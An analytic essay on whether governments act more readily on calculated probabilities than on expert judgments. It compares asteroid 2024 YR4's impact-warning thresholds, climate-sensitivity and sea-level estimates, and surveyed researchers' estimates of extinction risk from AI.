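# Why judgmental probability estimates move policymakers less than model-based ones

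## Two kinds of probability and what it means to move a government

Governments have to plan for disasters, and their advisers often attach a probability to each one. Some of these probabilities are calculated, as when astronomers work out an asteroid's orbit, epidemiologists simulate an outbreak, or climate scientists run models of the atmosphere and oceans. Others are the judgments of experts who have read the evidence, and these include most estimates of the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who work on risk often claim that officials respond to the calculated probabilities and disregard the judged ones.

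Two recent cases seem to bear them out. On January 29, 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modelers that the United Nations had recommended, officially notified the UN that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3% chance of striking Earth. The network sends a notice once the chance passes 1%, according to its *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). AI researchers had by then put higher odds on a far worse event, AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The 1,321 who answered a 2023 survey question about it gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*), but their answers started no official procedure.

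Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They reason that officials who restrict people's freedom owe the public a justification, and no one can show a skeptic where the numbers come from. Their argument is about what governments should do. It doesn't establish whether governments actually discount judgmental probabilities, since an official could follow a baseless number or ignore a sound one.

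### Between calculation and judgment

A model-based estimate is a probability that someone computes from stated equations, data and assumptions, so others can rerun the computation. A judgmental estimate is a probability that a person or group states from their own reading of the evidence, with no formula to rerun. Most real estimates combine the two.

Models depend on human choices. Christen and Conteh (2021), in *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases*, interviewed researchers who estimate how many deaths vaccines prevent. One of them said that modelers are given population figures and assumptions about vaccination coverage, and just run them through the model. If one of those assumptions is that every child who gets a first dose also gets the second, the result can mislead even when the arithmetic is careful. Friedman and Zeckhauser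 (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, point out that climate scientists who use different data sets or models often reach substantially different conclusions. Even for asteroids, Narayanan and Kapoor note, the long-run odds of a civilization-ending impact depend on extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has observed, and on a few physical assumptions about how much dust would ruin the world's harvests.

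Good forecasters often use statistical models and expert opinion in making their own guesses, as Leech and Yagudin note in IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). Statisticians, in turn, sometimes use human judgment to set the starting point of a Bayesian analysis, which revises an initial probability as data come in. Expert elicitation falls between judgment and modeling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, defines it as formalized methods for drawing probabilities out of experts and combining them. Others can repeat the procedure, though with different experts they may get a different number.

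An estimate's place on this scale depends roughly on how much of it a second team could reproduce independently. A second team could reproduce nearly all of an estimate of an asteroid's orbit, but almost none of an estimate of the risk of AI extinction. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for estimating that risk, and each figure is one person's assessment of factors such as how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to control. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasoning from a large 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks and found that the forecasters did not use quantitative models either.

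### What makes a probability a good one

The simplest source of a probability is a frequency, or how often something has happened in past cases. If a bus was late on 20 of the last 100 mornings, 20% is a sensible estimate of the chance that it will be late tomorrow.

A reference class is the set of cases someone chooses to count when estimating a probability. A car insurer might count accidents among all drivers in a city, then narrow the count to drivers of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that switching data sets might shift such an estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent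 AI or lose control of it. They concede that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since no reference class is ever obviously correct.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days to which she gave a 10% chance, so the weather on any single day can't prove her wrong. Most people are less well calibrated than they expect. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who estimated the chances that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, so they measure intuition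 more than careful staff work. Still, people presumably rely on the same intuitions when they read other experts' probabilities.

Many experts never face such a test. Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the unusually accurate predictors known as superforecasters, told a Harvard Kennedy School panel in June 2026 that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He said high-status forecasters have little reason to be more exact, because the best they can do is tie.

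Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself. If one mechanic gives an old car a 5% chance of breaking down on a long trip and another gives it 50%, the driver faces both the risk of a breakdown and uncertainty about how large that risk is. Policymakers faced a wider range of estimates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Analytic confidence is how well founded a probability is, and how far new evidence could shift it, regardless of how high or low the probability is. Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing a black card is one in two, a diamond one in four, and an ace one in thirteen, but all three figures are equally well founded. Equal probabilities can also differ in confidence. An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because she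 has not looked into the election at all.

They split confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion (which is close to what ambiguity means here) and responsiveness to new information. An estimate can rate high on one of these and low on another. Climate projections come from detailed simulations and still differ a good deal, while a person with a strong prior belief can feel sure on almost no evidence.

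In classical decision theory, someone who maximizes expected value multiplies the probability by the loss, so a 10% estimate carries the same weight whether it comes from accident records or a hunch. Only responsiveness clearly matters on that view, because it helps the decision-maker judge whether waiting is worth it. Friedman and Zeckhauser respond that public decisions carry an extra burden, since many people think it wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete justification. Officials also have a more selfish reason to care about the basis for an estimate. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, Fischhoff warns that decision-makers who do not know how firm their science is leave themselves open to opponents' attacks on weaknesses they never suspected.

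### What "moving" a government can mean

A probability can change what an official believes, what she pays attention to, where money goes, or what a binding rule requires. People use the word "moved" for all four. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) makes a similar distinction for warnings about foreign wars, which may win attention, shift attitudes or mobilize action.

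*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) divides the process more finely, into six steps. It reports a survey that asked Canadian social scientists whether they had passed their results to practitioners, and whether the practitioners had read and understood the work, cited it, tried to adopt it, let it influence a decision, and finally applied it. Each step depends on the one before, which suits a research report because somebody has to read it before using it. The sequence suits a probability of disaster less well, because one response can occur without the earlier ones.

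Policymakers can believe an estimate without acting on it. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden was sure the reactor was part of a weapons program but could report this only with low confidence, because his analysts could not find the program's other parts. Bush replied that his policy on preemptive strikes required an imminent threat, and he declined to strike. Friedman and Zeckhauser, who retell the episode, add that the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so taking time to study it further carried little risk.

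A warning can get policymakers' attention without leading to a rule. When employees of the AI company Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI could wipe out humanity, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that the House leadership was meanwhile preparing a vote on a narrow data-center bill and gave no sign of planning anything broader.

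Calculated numbers are also hard to link to specific decisions. Christen and Conteh interviewed seven researchers who produce vaccine estimates and six employees of the global health organizations that commission them. The organizations used the numbers to raise funds, to show donors their results and, over years, to form a general sense of which vaccines matter most, but neither group could trace a specific decision to a specific piece of modeling. Thirteen interviews is a small sample, but the finding fits Carol Weiss's 1977 argument, recalled by Conaway, that officials use research less to find solutions than to understand a problem. Officials also cite research to support positions they already hold, a use that does not seem to fit anywhere on the ladder, according to *Knowledge in process?*, a study of local health policy.

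A rule triggered the asteroid notice on schedule, and no politician had to be convinced first. The 1% threshold committed astronomers to warn governments, but it committed nobody to pay for deflecting an asteroid. A comparison between asteroids and AI therefore has to specify the kind of response beforehand. In September 2026, the judgmental AI estimate drew a fair amount of attention in Congress, but it did far worse than the asteroid estimate at triggering official procedures.

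### Rival explanations

Even when we compare the same kind of government response, estimates from different sources usually differ in other ways too. Wiener argues in CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that people neglect rare catastrophes because they have no recent example to picture and because very large losses numb them. We can probably set this aside for now, because it applies to both asteroids and AI. But asteroid and AI estimates also differ in several ways unrelated to modeling, any of which might explain how governments reacted.

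Officials may trust a track record more than a method. Leech and Yagudin point out that forecasters need a public record to gain credibility, which makes them easier to check than most experts. Hickman's *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise defends probabilities as a way to hold forecasters to account.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record carries over to extinction. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only about one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, a formula that grades probabilities once the outcome is known, the first forecaster's average advantage is around 0.01 on those events and around 0.0001 over all events. Because chance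 affects scores far more than that, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which grades squared error. A good record on elections therefore cannot show whether someone's 1% estimate for extinction should have been one in a million, though an official might still find the record persuasive.

Who gives the estimate may matter more than either. Space agencies calculated the asteroid figure and the UN passed it on. The AI warnings of September 2026 came from individual researchers, one of whom had just quit. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender, anonymously, that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

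Warnings also differ in how burdensome the first step is and who bears the burden. An asteroid notice requires a letter and some more telescope time, whereas the first steps lawmakers floated for AI included a pause on advanced systems. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a policy needs more explanation the more burdensome it is, and more still when the burden falls unevenly. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, under which the people and companies that benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a speculative risk. By this reasoning, a government might hesitate to act even on a perfectly calculated probability if doing so placed a large burden on a few people or companies.

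The estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 was also for a specific date, December 22, 2032. The survey question behind the 5% median was only about "future AI advances" and set no deadline, so an official could accept the figure in full and still leave the problem to a successor.

The last difference is whether anyone can do something about the threat. A World Economic Forum (2021) article advises people who give warnings to also propose a solution, preferably a small and concrete one, because decision-makers are glad to act when they know what to do. Leech and Yagudin quote a forecaster's account from COVID-19 that supports this. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, reportedly found that some of the most useful material he received contained no forecasts. It explained in general terms what was going on, so that people could think through their options.

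## How an agreed threshold turned a 1% asteroid risk into official action

Governments learned about 2024 YR4 through a procedure that astronomers and space agencies had agreed on years before anyone discovered the asteroid. The response is unusually well documented because NASA had Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on assignment to its planetary defense office, reconstruct the episode. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) draws on 900 emails and interviews with 36 experts.

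### From a point of light to a probability

A survey telescope in Chile detected the asteroid on December 27, 2024. It had passed Earth two days earlier, at a little over twice the Moon's distance. Telescopes in Arizona, Australia and Japan confirmed the sighting within hours. Three centers then calculated the orbit separately: NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, a European Space Agency (ESA) center in Italy, and NEODyS, also in Italy.

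Each observation gives the asteroid's position against the stars at a known time, with a small error. Software then finds the orbit with the smallest total squared distance from the measured positions. Because of the errors, many neighboring orbits fit almost as well. In Monte Carlo sampling, astronomers draw thousands of these orbits at random, favoring the ones that fit best, and run each forward to December 22, 2032. If 13 of every 1,000 sampled orbits hit Earth, the probability of impact is 1.3%. JPL used a quicker method to calculate the probability, and used Monte Carlo samples to map where the asteroid might be on that day.

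People still had to decide which observations to trust. The centers gave less weight to positions that some observatories sent without error estimates, and threw out others that relied on outdated star catalogs. Astronomers also searched old images for earlier sightings and rejected a suggested one from 2018 because the asteroid would have been far too faint for that telescope. Around January 21, JPL's estimate was 0.5%, ESA's was 0.99% and NEODyS's was 0.89%.

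The centers spent the next two days comparing data to find the source of the differences, but they kept their separate methods. In the slides *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, Farnocchia (2025), the JPL engineer who tracked the asteroid, reports that the centers accepted minor differences but agreed that all three should cross 1% at the same time. They crossed it on January 27. An outsider could rerun the orbit calculation, but when the number became official depended partly on the centers' agreement.

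By the peak on February 18, the centers' estimates had diverged again, to 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Nobody had to settle on one figure, because all three were above the 1% threshold for a warning and well below the next threshold of 10%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed so widely that almost any threshold would have had answers on both sides of it.

### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

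Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million km long, that every point on the line is equally likely, and that Earth, which is nearly 13,000 km wide, sits somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is 1%. New observations shorten the line to 650,000 km, with Earth still on it, so the chance rises to 2%. At 430,000 km it is 3%. Another night's data then shorten the line to a 200,000 km stretch that no longer includes Earth. The chance drops to zero, though the asteroid has been on the same path throughout.

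A 1% warning can be accurate even though it nearly always comes to nothing. Suppose a hundred asteroids each start with a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and astronomers then halve the line of positions each asteroid might occupy. Earth drops off the line in about fifty cases, and those probabilities fall to zero. The other fifty rise to 2%, so the average is still 1%. If the estimates are sound, the probability for about one asteroid in the hundred will keep climbing until a collision is certain. An official who sees a probability rise can't yet tell whether that asteroid will hit.

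On January 29, JPL's estimate of how far asteroid 2024 YR4 would pass from Earth had a margin of about 1.4 million km on either side. The margin shrank to 460,000 km by February 18 and 207,000 km by February 23. By then the best estimate was 268,000 km, so Earth lay outside the margin. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the probability of impact fell from 3.1% on February 18 to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28% and finally to 0.004%, or about one in 26,000.

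Astronomers had prepared officials for this. IAWN wrote in its first notice that the probability could climb to a couple of tens of percent by April but would more likely fall back below 1%. A week later Farnocchia presented simulations in which the estimate would probably end below 0.1% but could exceed 20% in the worst case. According to Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025), Detlef Koschny, who chairs the space agencies' planning group for asteroid threats, also explained the pattern to reporters. The estimate's sharp fall in late February therefore didn't look like a retraction, as it might have if the astronomers had published only the 1.3%.

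### Three thresholds and who acts at each

Koschny's group is the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), through which space agencies advise on how to deflect an asteroid. Between 2015 and 2017, SMPAG and IAWN worked out what should happen at each level of risk. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* lists three thresholds for acting on a threat from a near-Earth object (NEO).

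| Step | Probability | Size | Time to impact | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | above 1% | over 10 m | no limit | IAWN, which warns the UN and the public |
| Preparations on the ground | above 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years | no body named |
| Planning a space mission | above 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years | SMPAG |

The published reasons for the 1% threshold are mostly about how people would receive a warning. SMPAG describes it as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late, and as a figure that individuals and governments can understand. It also says an alert shows that the warning network is working. The reasons for the other thresholds are more technical. Most objects over 10 m could have some effect on the ground, and at 10% astronomers can work out the strip of Earth at risk well enough for towns to plan. Several decades of warning would leave time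 to send one spacecraft to study the asteroid before another tried to deflect it. The 1% threshold was therefore itself a judgment, but the astronomers had made and published it before they had a particular asteroid to apply it to.

On the evening of January 28, Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defense officer, emailed the agency's leadership and, a minute later, the White House science office, the emergency agency FEMA, the Space Force and the State Department. "This is not an exercise," the notification read. A 2017 NASA directive had made her office responsible for such notices, which helped because a new administration had taken office eight days earlier and its staff did not know the procedure. On January 29, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group the first such notice for any asteroid, and the UN office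 told all member states the next day.

IAWN's steering committee then decided in advance when it would write again. According to its *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), it would do so if the probability passed 10%, dropped below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. The probability dropped below 1%, and after a few days of further checks, IAWN gave the all-clear on February 24 in its *Final Notification* (2025).

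The threshold automatically triggered the warning but not mission planning. SMPAG decided not to begin it, although the asteroid would arrive within eight years, its impact probability was above 1%, and its estimated size of 40 to 90 m straddled the 50 m line. Kofler, the UN official who works with both groups, writes in *Near Earth Asteroids* that SMPAG's members thought it too early for specific plans. Borzych points out that the thresholds are recommendations, and that NASA thought planning could wait until the end of April or May with little time lost, because by then astronomers would have all the data they could get before 2028. This fits Friedman and Zeckhauser's idea of responsiveness, since new evidence was arriving every few nights and waiting for it did almost no harm.

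### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers grade asteroid risks on two scales. The Torino scale, which is meant for the public, rates each risk from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, based on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localized destruction. At that level, officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. Only Apophis has scored higher, briefly reaching level 4 in 2004.

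Adler (2005), in *Impact risk scale revised*, reports that astronomers toned down the scale's wording after five years of often controversial warnings, hoping to keep the public informed without needless alarm. They changed the label for Level 1 from events "meriting careful monitoring" to "normal."

Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, thought the Torino scale suitable for the public but too coarse for specialists. It gives a collision 90 days away the same score as one 90 years away. Because it uses whole numbers, nearly identical cases can get different scores. That happened to 2024 YR4 in its first days, when the centers based in Italy calculated a slightly higher probability than JPL and scored it 1, while JPL scored it 0.

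They proposed the Palermo scale for specialists. It compares the asteroid with the background risk, meaning the chance that any object of the same size or larger will hit Earth in the same period. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, JPL's explanation for the public, gives the formula:

PS = log₁₀ [ P / (f × T) ], where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the probability of impact, T is the number of years until the possible impact, E is its energy in megatons of TNT, and f is the yearly chance of a random impact at least that energetic. A value of 0 means that the asteroid is as likely to hit as a random object of at least that energy is over the same period. At −2 it is 1% as likely, and at +2 it is a hundred times as likely.

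On February 18, the impact probability P was 0.031 and the time to the possible impact T was 7.84 years. JPL estimated the energy at about 7.7 megatons, for an asteroid 55 m wide entering the atmosphere at 17.2 km per second. At that energy, f is about 0.0059 a year, or one such impact in roughly 170 years. Multiplying f by 7.84 years gives a background risk of about 4.6% by the end of 2032. Dividing 3.1% by 4.6% gives 0.67, and the logarithm of 0.67 is −0.17. JPL published −0.18, and the difference comes from rounding.

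So the asteroid was at most about two-thirds as likely to hit Earth as a random object of its size or larger. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured its width as 60 m, plus or minus 7 m, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*. That width raises the estimated impact energy to around 10 megatons and the ratio to about 0.85, so the risk was still below the background. On January 29, when IAWN sent its notice and the official response began, the ratio was under 0.3, meaning that by the Palermo scale a random impact of that size was more than three times as likely as a hit by 2024 YR4.

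However, this result depends heavily on the background rate. Farnocchia estimates one impact of this size in about 5,000 years, while the Palermo formula gives one in 170. At Farnocchia's rate, the background risk by 2032 is 0.16%, so the asteroid's impact risk was already about eight times the background on January 29 and about twenty times at its peak. The Palermo formula uses a simple curve that Chesley and colleagues fitted to estimates from 1994, which relied largely on counts of craters on the Moon. Scientists at JPL contributed to both rates, which differ by a factor of about thirty.

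This could reasonably have confused an official deciding whether the asteroid was worth worrying about. But nobody had to resolve the confusion before sending the notice, because the 1% threshold depends only on the asteroid's own impact probability and size. Chesley and colleagues also warned that the impact probabilities available in 2002 could be off by a factor of ten or more, though usually by much less. A fixed threshold doesn't remove that error, but it settles in advance what people will do with the estimate they have.

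### Cheap steps and costly ones

The steps that followed the 1.3% estimate were modest. Officials sent emails and held a video call, the UN office distributed a circular, and astronomers discussed the asteroid at an already scheduled meeting in Vienna. More than 60 observatories and other facilities contributed over 500 observations. Some of the telescope time was valuable, but nobody had to close a business or leave home, so no official had to defend the decision to people it had harmed.

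People held back from expensive steps. In February, ESA asked whether Lucy, a NASA spacecraft on a mission to asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit, could photograph 2024 YR4. The Lucy team thought it might be feasible, but even studying the idea further would have involved significant risk and cost. JPL calculated that ground telescopes could improve the estimate of the asteroid's orbit just as much within a month, and ESA never made a formal request.

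NASA was also cautious about publishing maps of the strip of Earth at risk, which ran from the eastern Pacific to South Asia and included Bogotá, Lagos and Mumbai. Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defense officer, asked outside organizations to match NASA's public messages and said it was premature to put such maps online. The official notice listed only oceans and broad regions. NASA reasoned that a map would leave out the much larger area of space through which the asteroid could pass safely. A map could also have lowered property prices in cities on the strip, even though the chance of an impact was only 1%.

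It is hard to tell from this case alone whether governments responded to the calculated risk or to the notification rule. Apophis, an asteroid about 335 m wide, offers a partial comparison. In December 2004 its probability of hitting Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7%. Its rating on the Palermo scale reached 1.10, which is more than twelve times the background risk and far above 2024 YR4's highest rating. But IAWN did not exist yet, and no agreed threshold required anyone to notify the UN.

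The other comparison is with the same asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon, which grew as its chance of hitting Earth vanished. It reached about 4% in the spring of 2025, higher than the Earth figure had ever been, and stayed there for most of a year. Debris from a lunar impact might have endangered satellites, yet the thresholds cover only impacts on Earth, and IAWN lists no formal notice about the Moon. In *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*, Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025) suggested that the monitoring centers add lunar impacts to their routine work. The Webb telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that it will pass the Moon at about 22,900 km, give or take 800.

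Both comparisons are imperfect, because an impact on the Moon matters much less than one in Lagos, and asteroid science has changed since 2004. Still, in both cases astronomers had calculated a probability above 1%, and no rule required anyone to report it to the UN. Having such a rule seems to explain much of the official action in 2025.

The threshold has also been used only once. Farnocchia expects an asteroid of this size to reach a 1% probability about once in 50 years. But Borzych reports that two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do, and NASA expects more alerts to follow. Officials might read later notices less carefully than the first, particularly if the earlier asteroids missed.

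### What larger spending followed

Besides warnings, governments have paid for asteroid searches and a deflection test. NASA funds the network of telescopes that found 2024 YR4 and is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids in infrared light. ESA has been assembling a survey telescope called Flyeye. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, to test whether a collision could deflect it. Kofler writes that the mission, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about 33 minutes.

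None of these projects was a response to a calculated probability that a particular asteroid would hit Earth. Dimorphos was a practice target and posed no danger. Surveys look for asteroids that nobody has found yet, so there are no orbits from which to calculate a probability. The case for them rests on the background risk, which JPL's scientists put at both one in 170 years and one in 5,000.

A visible disaster may have mattered more. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 m wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the energy of roughly half a megaton of TNT, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people. That year the UN's space committee endorsed the plans for IAWN and SMPAG, and in January 2016 NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office.

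The effort began before the Chelyabinsk explosion. In 2005, the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 m wide. Borzych attributes the field's growth to strategic decisions its leaders made over decades, although he was writing for the office they ran and might be expected to favor that explanation. Chelyabinsk probably sped up the work, but it's hard to say by how much.

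SMPAG says it set the size limit for ground preparations as low as 20 m because of the surprising damage at Chelyabinsk. In the same document, it puts the object at about 18 m, so an exact repeat would fall just short of the limit. A repeat would also score 0 on the Torino scale, even if astronomers were certain it would hit, because the scale gives 0 to anything under a megaton.

Governments have also let useful equipment go. The giant radar telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico collapsed in December 2020. When 2024 YR4 was discovered four years later, the only radar available was at Goldstone in California, and by about December 29 it could no longer observe the asteroid, just as the Torino level was rising to 1. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer at JPL, told Borzych that Arecibo could still have observed it after that and would probably have ruled out a collision early on. In that case the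 probability would never have reached 1%, and the UN would not have made its announcement.

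## Climate estimates, where models and expert judgment answer the same question

Three centers could calculate the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, so nobody asked a panel of experts to guess it. Climate scientists can calculate a lot too, but they don't understand some important processes, such as the breakup of ice sheets, well enough to model them reliably, so they fill those gaps with judgment. For the ice of Greenland and Antarctica, some researchers ran models and others asked experts for probabilities, which gave coastal planners both kinds of estimate for the same event. Sea-level rise is therefore the closest thing to a direct test of whether officials prefer calculated numbers.

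### A range that outlasted the models behind it

In 1979, the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the studies that predicted warming from carbon dioxide and judge how certain they were. Nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their National Research Council report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), considered only what would happen if carbon dioxide rose by a known amount, not how much fuel people would burn.

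Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The more realistic models available to Charney's group put it between 2 and 3.5 °C. The group estimated a value near 3 °C "with a probable error of 1.5°C," as quoted in The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right*, and 1.5 to 4.5 °C became the standard range. No model produced either end of that range. The scientists widened the models' results because they knew the models handled clouds and some other things badly. Someone with the code could have rerun the models but could not have reproduced the widening that way.

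The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, repeated the range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007, put it back to 1.5 °C in 2013, and narrowed the range to 2.5–4 °C in 2021.

In 1998, van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley described the 1.5 to 4.5 °C range as an "anchoring device," a fixed point that held scientists and policymakers together while the underlying science changed. They argued that it lasted because its imprecision let different groups interpret the same numbers differently. Its meaning did shift. In older statistical usage, a "probable error" marks a range with an even chance of containing the true value, but in 2013 the IPCC gave the same range a probability of at least 66%. A single temperature range suits policymakers because, as Lahn writes in *Boundary Objects*, they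 want something certain and simple, and few people outside the modeling community can easily follow climate models.

The estimate has held up fairly well. Over the next 40 years, carbon dioxide rose by about 21% and the world warmed by about 0.66 °C, which is roughly what a sensitivity of 2.5 °C would produce. This is a crude check, because the oceans delay some of the warming and other gases and air pollution also affect temperature.

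Governments therefore relied for decades on a range based partly on the judgment of nine people. But the White House had requested it, the National Academy endorsed it, and it looked like model output. Its influence doesn't show how officials would treat a judgment without those advantages.

### How IPCC authors grade their findings

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) later gave authors rules for showing how sure they are on two scales, likelihood and confidence.

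Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, expressed in fixed words. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Authors may take the probability from observations, model runs or a formal survey of experts. They use the same words in each case, so a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the probability was calculated or judged.

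Confidence is how well founded a finding is, much like the analytic confidence of intelligence analysts. A team of authors rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then picks one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. No formula turns the ratings into a level, so two teams could grade the same evidence differently. Authors have to explain their reasoning in the chapter, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account. A likelihood stated without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence.

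Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues use both scales in *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, the IPCC's 2021 chapter on the oceans and ice, to describe the future of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. They write that the currents will "very likely" weaken this century, which means a probability of at least 90%. They also have "medium confidence" that the weakening won't include an abrupt collapse before 2100. That phrase doesn't stand for a probability, though an official could easily read it as fifty-fifty.

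Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier values. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group talks. The Charney range may have lasted because later estimates stayed too close to it, or because the evidence kept supporting it.

Most readers misinterpret the IPCC's probability terms even when they can look up the definitions. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) analyzed surveys in which people read sentences from an IPCC report and could consult its table of terms. Only 27% of the British readers' estimates and 25% of the Australians' fell within the IPCC's ranges. Americans in the same survey took "very likely" to mean anything from about 65% up. These readers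 were members of the public, but professionals have also misread the terms in the IPCC's sea-level estimates.

### Two estimates of the same ice

The ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty about how far the sea will rise. Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating shelves of ice hold it back. If warm water and air destroy the shelves, the ice behind them could flow into the sea much faster. Researchers disagree about whether tall cliffs of exposed ice would then collapse under their own weight, a process called marine ice-cliff instability.

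Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, trace how IPCC authors dealt with uncertainty about Antarctic ice. In 1990, 1995 and 2001, they thought a large loss of ice within a century improbable and left it out of their sea-level tables. By 2007 researchers had observed changes that the models could not explain, and the IPCC authors declined to give any probability. In 2013 they gave one again. They took a range that covered 90% of the model results and judged that the true figure had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it, because the models left things out. They added in the text that a collapse of Antarctic ice could raise the sea by several tenths of a meter more.

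Many planners missed that correction. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the 2013 figures and had no IPCC author to explain them. Four gave the range a 90% probability, in effect keeping the modeled range but dropping the experts' correction to it. The fifth gave it at least 66%, and none gave it the intended two-thirds. The cause seems to have been confusion rather than distrust of judgment, since the explanation was in a footnote.

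For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 ice-sheet scientists for estimates at workshops held in Washington and near London in 2018. Each expert gave low, middle and high figures for snowfall, melting and ice flow, for a world 2 °C warmer than before industrialization and for one 5 °C warmer. The organizers weighted the experts by their accuracy on test questions with known answers, and eight of the 22 counted in the final result.

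The table compares their results for 5 °C of warming with the 2021 IPCC figures for very high emissions, the closest match. Each entry is the median rise by 2100 in centimeters, with the 17th and 83rd percentiles in parentheses. The starting dates differ slightly, since the experts counted from 2000 and the IPCC from the average of 1995–2014.

| Estimate | Greenland | Antarctica | Total sea-level rise |
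|---|---|---|---|
| Models of ice physics (Fox-Kemper and colleagues, medium confidence) | 13 (9–18) | 12 (3–34) | 77 (63–101) |
| Expert judgment (Bamber and colleagues) | 23 (10–60) | West 18 (3–46), East 2 (−4 to 11) | 111 (79–174) |
| Models and judgment together (Fox-Kemper and colleagues, low confidence) | 18 (9–59) | 19 (2–56) | 88 (63–160) |

The experts' total is partly modeled, because Bamber and colleagues added standard projections for warming seawater, glaciers and water stored on land. The models' and experts' estimates differ less at the median than at the upper end. For Greenland, the models' upper figure is 18 cm and the experts' is 60 cm. The experts' judgments imply about a one-in-twenty chance that sea level will rise by more than 238 cm.

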